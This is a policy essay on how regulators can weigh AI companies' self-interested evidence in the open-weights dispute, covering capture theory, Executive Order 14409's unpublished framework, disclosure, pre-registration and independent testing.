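The effect reverses when companies are penalized for hiding evidence. The American road safety agency fined Honda $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. Under such a rule, a company hides bad results to keep the regulator's opinion of its product higher than it deserves, but it must expect other people's evidence to correct that opinion. Hiding becomes less attractive as more companies present evidence, so an additional speaker always helps the regulator. The European AI Act and California's SB 53 both require developers to report serious incidents, which makes rival companies' evidence more useful.

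Making speakers declare their financial interests can lead them to share less information. Onuchic (2022), in *Advisors with Hidden Motives*, studies a seller who gives buyers information to steer them towards more profitable products. If buyers can see which products are more profitable, steering no longer works, and the seller may reveal less. A cloud company that publishes comparisons of the models it hosts could respond in the same way. This is less of a worry in a public dispute about a ban, because the main companies' accounts already show how they earn their money.

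### Opposed advocates against one neutral investigator

The cases so far involve companies that already have their evidence, but finding evidence often takes money or effort. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argued in *Advocates* that two people who each make the case for one side can be better at finding it than a single neutral investigator.

In their model, as Beniers and colleagues describe it, an official can tighten a rule, loosen it or leave it alone. There may be evidence for tightening, for loosening, for both or for neither. If both kinds turn up, they cancel out and the rule stays. The official can pay investigators only according to the final decision, because the decision is easier to verify than the quality of the evidence.

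Suppose each of the two searches costs $100,000 and has a 40% chance of finding evidence. A neutral investigator earns a bonus if the rule changes in either direction. After finding evidence for tightening, the investigator has no reason to look for evidence against it, which could only cancel the bonus. Even if the investigator has to decide in advance whether to do both searches, the second is worthwhile only if the bonus is at least $1.25 million. The official would pay that bonus 48% of the time, or $600,000 on average, for searches that cost $200,000. If each search had a 50% chance or better, no bonus would be large enough.

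When there are two advocates, one earns a bonus only if the official tightens the rule, and the other only if the official loosens it. Each has a 24% chance of winning, so a bonus of about $417,000 is enough, and the official pays the two advocates $200,000 in total on average.

A regulator does not have to hire advocates in the dispute over open weights, because companies with a stake, such as the chip seller and the closed developer in the pricing example, already have reason to fund research on a ban. But each company will look only for findings that help it. Neither has a financial reason to look for a cheap precaution that would leave both companies' profits unchanged, even if it would prevent a great deal of harm.

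The public may also have no advocate. In the example, buyers as a group lose 694 from the ban, but if there are thousands of them, none loses enough to justify paying for a study. The possible victims of a future biological attack have far more at stake but don't know who they are. Non-profits such as Mozilla and the Center for AI Policy do part of this advocacy, with much smaller budgets than the companies have.

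Unequal budgets can skew the evidence. In *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) compared a court that hears the best evidence from each side with an idealised neutral investigator who averages all the evidence. Interested parties know more, but the investigator is neutral. Kobayashi and Froeb found that neither system is always better.

If test results vary around a true score of 50, with a typical spread of 10 points, a company that runs 20 tests and reports only the highest will report about 69 on average. A rival that can afford only five tests and reports the lowest will report about 38. A regulator that averages the two scores will get 53.5, which leans towards the richer company.

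The order of speaking can also matter. Beniers and colleagues show that if one advocate finds evidence early, the other may give up, unless the official also pays for preserving the status quo. This costs less if the advocates search in turn, because the official can adjust the second advocate's reward to what the first one found, but decisions take longer. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) compares many ways of consulting interested people and finds that consulting opposed parties in public, one after another, is the only minimal arrangement that gives everyone what they would get if all the facts were known and also withstands collusion. A regulator could approximate this by publishing the companies' comments and then inviting replies.

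### Bootleggers and Baptists

People with no financial interest in a rule may support it alongside people who have one. The American economist Bruce Yandle described this in 1983 using laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they believed drinking was wrong, especially on the Sabbath. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because the laws removed their legal competitors for a day. Yandle argued that rules often last when they have both kinds of supporter, since the Baptists give politicians a respectable public reason and the bootleggers supply money and effort.

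On both sides of the open-weights dispute, companies with a commercial stake have allies who don't share it. A closed developer that wants limits on the strongest open models has allies who fear a catastrophe and have no model to sell. On the other side, Nvidia has allies such as the non-profit EleutherAI. Microsoft and the advocates for disabled workers were a similar pair in the earlier Massachusetts fight over file formats.

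Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists on moral grounds and the bootleggers for profit. The Baptists' reasons are no weaker because bootleggers share their position, but their sincerity is not evidence that a rule drafted by bootleggers is sound. Someone who mainly wanted people to drink less would also want the police to shut down bootleggers, so a law that ignored bootleggers would be suspicious. A regulator can examine an AI rule the same way, by asking which details only its commercial supporters need.

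Concern about dangerous abilities does not explain very well why a mandatory testing rule would cover open-weight models but exempt equally capable closed ones. Anthropic's proposal covers both. It would affect open models more heavily, but people with no commercial interest could also want that.

The regulator should also ask whether the groups reached their views independently. If a closed developer pays for a safety group's campaign, or a chipmaker funds an open-source foundation, the group's support adds less evidence to the company's own. The group may have held the same view before it received the money, but the donor probably chose it for that reason, and the regulator hears more from it than from groups that nobody funds.

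### What a stake leaves untouched

A regulator should take a company's stake into account when weighing its testimony, because accepting testimony means relying on the speaker, and the speaker's reasons for talking affect how much it is worth. Arguments and data should not be discounted this way. If Nvidia provides a chain of reasoning, the regulator can check each step, and a valid step is valid whoever took it. Rejecting that reasoning because Nvidia has an interest in selling chips would be an ad hominem fallacy.

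Once others have repeated the attacks in Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3, a regulator doesn't need to discount its finding about that model's safeguards. The study's finding about Claude rests more on Anthropic's word, so the regulator has to allow for the company's interest in selling Claude.

A stake still gives the regulator a reason to ask what is missing. If a chipmaker pays for 20 tests and publishes the three that make open models look safest, those three results are accurate but a poor guide to the other 17. A company with a large budget will probably find the best arguments for its own side, so the regulator should look for the best opposing arguments before deciding. A regulator without the time or expertise to check a technical argument is relying on the company's word that the argument is sound, so the discount for testimony applies.

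Leaders who argue for policies that benefit their company may well be sincere, because it is easy to believe what is in one's own interest. In a 1995 experiment, the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues gave pairs of students the same file about a motorcycle accident and asked them to negotiate a settlement, one for the injured rider and one for the driver. Among pairs who learned their roles before reading the file, 28% failed to agree, compared with 6% of pairs who learned them afterwards. Apparently, students who already knew their roles interpreted the facts in their own side's favour. People at AI companies have much longer to develop this bias, have salaries and shares at stake, and work with colleagues who often joined because they already shared the company's views.

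A stake in the outcome weakens a speaker's testimony even when the speaker is sincere. The likelihood ratio depends on whether the speaker would have said the same thing if the facts had been different, and an executive who would have honestly believed it either way gives the regulator no more information than one who would have lied. Penalties for false statements also do little to correct honest mistakes.

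A sincere speaker may be more willing to say in advance what evidence would change their mind, and the regulator can ask for this. OpenAI did something similar when it tested gpt-oss against its own threshold for high risk. Outsiders could at least see the threshold and argue about whether it was too high.

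## How regulators gather and check evidence from interested firms

American agencies usually collect evidence about a policy by asking the public for written comments. Anyone can comment, and an agency that has proposed a binding rule must consider the comments before finalizing it. Most comments appear online, as they did in NTIA's 2024 consultation on open weights, so researchers can check the evidence companies give for their claims.

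*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) studied comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies. The researchers started with 13,698 comments and excluded copies of form letters and comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, leaving 2,664. A language model found the sources that each comment cited, and the researchers checked its accuracy against comments they had marked by hand. They then compared how much different groups cited in comments of the same length. The table shows each group's result relative to businesses, which are set to 1.

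| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Some of the gaps could be due to chance, including those in the trade associations' figure for research and in the universities' and government bodies' figures for legal sources. Businesses mostly cited websites, while their trade associations cited far more legal sources, which suggests that companies and associations divide the work.

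About 42% of the research articles that commenters cited were preprints, which had not yet passed peer review, and this share did not differ reliably between groups. More than half of the commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once. Just 38 of the 779 commenters, including 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses, made 55% of these self-citations. Preprints made up 64% of businesses' citations to their own research, compared with 39% for universities, though the business figure is based on only 117 citations.

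Tran and colleagues conclude that companies are not overwhelming regulators with technical information through public comments alone. But citation counts don't measure the quality of the evidence. A cited website might be a careful technical report or an advertisement, and a chipmaker can describe its own sales without citing a source. The study also could not measure how the comments affected policy.

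*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments on them. Agencies tended to change their rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but did not do so for other groups. Business had more influence when it supplied a larger share of the comments. This pattern does not prove that agencies gave in to pressure, because a company may ask for a change when a rule has a real defect.

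Tran and colleagues describe a more recent study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules issued from 2017 to 2023. In about two thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change. Love thinks that agencies often acknowledge comments from well-funded groups to protect their rules in court, and then do what they had planned.

### What counts as regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies bend the rules meant to control them to serve themselves instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the normal result of regulation. A company with a lot to gain or lose will spend money to influence a rule, while each member of the public has too little at stake to bother. One of Stigler's examples was the truck weight limits that American states set in the 1930s. States where farmers owned many trucks tended to allow heavier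 trucks, and states where railways competed with trucks over short distances tended to be stricter.

Companies can capture regulators without bribing them. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) note in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that capture often works through companies' greater expertise, people who move between industry and government, and influence over which problems officials discuss. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how this happens in the United States. Of these, 15 mentioned companies' power to set the agenda, 13 direct advocacy, 10 influence over academics and 9 control of information. These counts reflect the experts' informed opinions and don't measure how much influence companies have.

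The experts mostly feared that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules or none. In the dispute over open weights, it could also lead to a strict rule if closed developers persuaded a government to restrict their open-weight rivals. A regulator therefore can't use a rule's strictness to tell whether capture has happened.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter proposed a more demanding test in 2013. Someone who alleges capture should explain what the public interest required and show that the policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. They should also show that the industry sought this change and did enough to have plausibly caused much of it. The fact that a rule suits a company does not establish any of these points.

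### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. In the text, which appeared as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he gave two reasons for his approach. The United States leads in AI because it refuses to burden its companies with rules, and more capable AI creates new risks to national security. He asked officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days:

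- The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, would decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability.
- Developers could ask the government whether a model they were building counted. If it did, they could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
- Developers and officials would choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure could prepare their defences.

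The order does not authorise mandatory licensing for model releases. Whether its framework covers a model depends only on the model's hacking ability, not on whether the weights are open or closed.

The White House said it finished the framework by its 1 August deadline, but it did not publish the document. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said the government had no duty to broadcast everything unclassified. The public therefore knows the framework's contents only from people who attended a meeting on 4 August.

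The framework reportedly differs from the order in one important way. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy as sources for the exemption of open models. The Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) describes the exemption as covering open models from American companies. Chinese developers would probably not have volunteered their models to the NSA anyway.

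### Who was in the room

Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the deadline. More companies attended the meeting on 4 August. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, named Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, also named Google.

| Company | Main income in AI | Reported part in the talks | Reported effect of the framework |
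|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed models | Commented on draft, attended | Probably covered |
| OpenAI | Closed models | Commented on draft, attended | Probably covered |
| Google | Cloud, chips, closed models, advertising | Commented on draft, attended | Probably covered for Gemini, open models exempt |
| Microsoft | Cloud, with a share in OpenAI | Attended | Unknown |
| Meta | Models for its own apps, open and closed | Attended | Perhaps not covered |
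| Nvidia | Chips | Attended | Open models exempt |
| SpaceX | Grok models and data centres | None reported | Perhaps not covered |

Forlini's sources said that a variety of smaller companies attended the meeting, but Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that officials generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from their discussions. Both could be true if a few small companies attended but had no part in the drafting.

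Nvidia gained from the exemption because the government review does not delay free open-weight models that run on its chips. The review does burden closed developers. If open-weight models trail theirs by four months and a review delays each closed model by one month, a closed developer could lose a quarter of the time it has to sell a model before a free one catches up. The real loss may be smaller, since the developer can run its own tests during the same 30 days, and a rival that copies a model's outputs also has to wait for its release.

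The review is also less voluntary than it sounds. Ten days after the order, the government used export controls to force Anthropic's two models off the market, and two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at officials' request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to a licence. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion in June. Executives told the Journal that skipping the review would be risky, especially if somebody later raised safety concerns about the model.

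Closed developers also gained, because they learned how the review works before anyone else and could help choose which organisations get early access to new models. Just Security notes that companies usually join voluntary schemes out of self-interest. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, 28 groups from the left and the right warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench their models, disadvantage open-source laboratories and enable capture. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported a similar complaint, that the government may be deciding who gets a head start.

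One account of capture is that Nvidia got its models out of the review. The opposite account is that the leading closed developers used a private process to strengthen their lead. Both fit the public facts reasonably well, so the outcome alone cannot establish either.

### Did lobbying produce the exemption?

The timing suggests that the firms may have influenced the framework. The order of 2 June treated open and closed models alike, but by 4 August the framework reportedly covered only closed ones. Between those dates, Nvidia and Microsoft led the open-weights letter. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before the meeting. Nvidia's staff then joined talks where officials and companies discussed open models.

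But the administration had its own reasons to exempt open models. Paul Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan* records that the administration's AI plan encouraged them in July 2025, a year before the letter. Dahlkamp and colleagues say the administration wanted to control security risks without regulating so heavily that America lost the race with China. Officials may also have thought the exemption made little practical difference, because the best American open models were worse at hacking than the closed ones. The administration might well have exempted open models even without Huang's involvement.

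The case is unproven under Carpenter's test. Nvidia clearly wanted the exemption, and the policy apparently moved in its favour, but nobody outside the talks knows what Huang asked for or whether officials had already decided. Whether the exemption harms the public is also disputed. It exempts the models that developers cannot withdraw, but it spares small developers a process they may not be able to afford.

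Earlier drafts could settle part of the question. If a draft from before 24 July already covered only closed models, the open-weights letter cannot have caused the exemption. If the condition first appeared after Huang's visit, the case for influence would be much stronger. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the non-profit's lawsuit, filed on 1 September, for records of the framework, its legal basis and the companies involved.

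According to Mitchell, officials told companies in August that they were considering whether to extend the framework to open-weight models. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, that the administration still had not published the framework on 13 October. Forlini reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to keep it private "baffling". The secrecy is especially harmful to a regulator who wants to weigh companies' claims, because companies that heard the discussion could not publicly challenge one another's evidence without revealing what was in the framework, and those outside it did not know what there was to challenge.

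### Declaring income and shareholdings

Regulators could require every company that comments on an AI rule to state how much it earns from chips, cloud computing, hosting, models and applications, which AI companies it owns shares in, and which are large customers. Microsoft would list its 27% stake in OpenAI next to its cloud revenue. Large listed companies already collect most of this information, so reporting it would take them little extra work. A start-up might have to reveal its revenue to competitors, but it could report ranges.

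A company could get around the requirement by speaking through others. Tran and colleagues' finding about trade associations suggests that companies already do this for some purposes, so the declaration would have to include donors. The US Supreme Court similarly requires outside groups that file arguments in a case to name anyone, other than themselves, their members and their lawyers, who paid for the preparation of their brief. Companies could also choose convenient categories, such as by counting sales of access to a partner's closed model as cloud revenue, so the regulator should write the definitions.

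Disclosing a conflict of interest can also backfire. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had volunteers guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it close up. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20, or about $24 when they had to disclose this incentive. Perhaps they felt that the warning gave them permission to exaggerate. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the exaggeration.

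Readers can also overreact to a declaration. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) asked 269 doctors to judge summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors were much less willing to prescribe a drug when the summary named a drug company as the funder, and they marked down rigorous trials as much as sloppy ones. A regulator who reads Nvidia's declaration might likewise dismiss a sound test because Nvidia ran it. Declarations are most useful for claims that officials cannot check themselves.

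### Data with every claim

Regulators could require a company that claims an open model is safe, or dangerous, to hand over the tests behind the claim, including the ones that went badly. Drug regulation shows how much this matters. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) compared what companies had sent the US drug regulator about 12 antidepressants with what appeared in journals.

| Regulator's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as negative | Not published |
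|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or doubtful | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read only the journals would have thought 94% of antidepressant trials had succeeded. The regulator knew the true figure was 51%, because companies had to submit every trial to get a drug approved.

An AI regulator would need the same kind of record, with developers registering each test before running it, so that it could ask about any missing results. Registration works only if someone enforces it. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues (2020) checked more than 4,000 clinical trials whose results had to be reported under American law, and found that sponsors had reported only 41% on time. A developer could also run informal tests first and register only those it expected to pass.

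Data requirements create two other problems. The full record of an attack test might teach criminals how to attack, so the regulator has to keep some of it confidential. Officials must also read what they receive. The law professor Wendy Wagner uses the term "information capture" for cases in which well-funded companies gain an advantage through the volume of technical material they send. An agency with ten engineers could accept only the raw results, a two-page summary and the code needed to repeat the main test. For open-weight models, the agency can run the test again itself.

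### Testers whom the developer does not choose

The US government already runs some tests itself through CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, which has no models to sell but which politicians can weaken. In May 2026 CAISI agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported that the White House curbed the centre's work the next month.

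The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that, under the order, the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in research centres that work for the government under long-term contracts, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money. The extra step would take time, but these centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff. However, they depend on the Defense Department, which is itself an interested party because it wants to use the most capable AI.

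Another option is to let private companies do the testing. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), written before Dean Ball joined OpenAI, proposes that the government authorise several competing private certifiers. Developers that chose to take part and passed would get protection from lawsuits over harm caused by their users' misuse. Competition might make certifiers faster and cheaper, but developers could also favour lenient ones. The big credit-rating agencies were paid by the banks whose securities they rated, and before 2008 they gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. Ball's plan includes safeguards against certifiers competing by being lenient.

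Certification could also put open-weight developers at a disadvantage. If a certifier required developers to monitor users, most open-weight developers could not comply, and their closed rivals would have legal protection that they lacked. Ball acknowledges this problem but leaves it for later.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how to make auditors less lenient. Factories there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to a random half of the factories in their study. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and those factories then polluted less. An AI regulator could fund testers through a levy on developers and assign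 them in the same way.

Companies can still prepare for a test they know is coming. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. A closed developer could similarly submit a cautious version of its model and later sell a different one. Ball notes that developers update models almost weekly, which makes such a switch hard to distinguish from an ordinary update. This would be harder for an open-weight developer, because anyone can compare the file it published with the file that passed. Testers would also have to try altering that file, as OpenAI proposed in 2024.

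### Thresholds that ignore how a model is released

The order's classified test could become the basis for mandatory rules. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that such rules would need a government benchmark that can detect dangerous abilities. If the same score triggered the same duties for every model, no company could get an exemption by changing how it releases its model.

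A threshold that treats open and closed models alike can still favour one side, depending on what it measures. Suppose the duties begin at a score of 50 on a hacking test.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Score with all safeguards removed | 60 | 45 |
| Score that a determined user can reach | 20 | 45 |
| Score that a determined user can reach after a rival's update | 20 | 55 |

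If officials test the models with all safeguards removed, only the closed model faces duties, as it reportedly does under the August framework. If they measure what a determined user can get out of each model, neither faces duties at first. Once an update improves the open-weight model, only that model does, because its users can strip its safeguards. Closed developers will therefore want regulators to test models with safeguards on, and Nvidia will want them removed for as long as open models trail. Officials could publish both scores, since the score without safeguards shows what would happen if someone stole the closed model's weights, and the other shows what users can do today.

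Ball argues that a fixed threshold covers more models as AI improves, until it includes small companies that cannot afford to comply. A relative threshold such as "state-of-the-art" avoids this, but a dangerous model would no longer be reviewed once somebody built a better one. Ball would regulate leading companies as a whole instead of particular models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommends something similar, because what an AI system can do depends on the software and computing around the model as well as the model itself. A company could respond by moving its open releases into a separate small firm, and company-level rules would not reach a Chinese developer whose weights anyone can download.

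Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass. It also stops outsiders from checking whether the test is fair to both kinds of model. The government could publish old test questions after replacing them, as some examination boards do.

### Asking what would change a company's mind

Regulators could ask every company to state, before testing, which result would change its position. Nvidia might say how many simulated networks an open model would have to take over before the company accepted a delay. Anthropic might say how a model would have to perform before the company supported releasing its weights. The July signatories' phrase "real and demonstrated harms" would not count as an answer, since nobody could tell when that condition had been met.

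Since around 2000, medical researchers have had to register in advance which outcome will decide whether a treatment worked, so they can no longer search through their results for one that looks good. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) compared large American trials of heart disease treatments from before and after the change. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published afterwards. Other things may have changed at the same time, but registration is a plausible cause of much of the drop.

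Regulators could ask each company to name a result that would change its position on restricting open-weight models. This remedy would take the least work, at one extra page per comment. Companies could easily game it by naming a result that will never happen, such as proof that an open model caused a mass-casualty attack. Regulators can limit this by accepting only results that a test could produce within a year. A company might also refuse to commit itself, on its lawyers' advice. Officials could not punish the refusal, but they could publish it next to competitors' answers. A company could go back on its promise, though it would have to explain why in public.

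### Paying for people with no stake

Buyers of AI services, and people who might suffer from an attack, rarely send regulators test results. In other fields, some governments arrange funding for groups that represent the public. California's utilities commission can order utilities to reimburse consumer groups for legal and expert costs if the groups contribute substantially to a decision on, for example, electricity prices. The utilities recover the money through customers' bills. In Europe, the non-profit Finance Watch began in 2011 as a counterweight to bank lobbying, and the EU has funded part of its work.

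An AI regulator could use a levy on large developers and chipmakers to pay universities and consumer groups to run tests and respond to company claims. Tran and colleagues' figures suggest that these groups would use evidence well, since they cite more of it than companies do. But they also appear among the heaviest users of their own work, so officials should check their submissions too. Some academics also rely on AI companies for money or computing, so anyone who receives public funding should make the same declaration as the companies.

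Groups that depend on a regulator's grants have a reason to want more regulation. Under a scheme like California's, they may also avoid arguments that the commission is unlikely to accept. A fixed grant for repeating a company's tests would weaken that incentive, because the group would get the same amount whether or not its results agreed with the company's.
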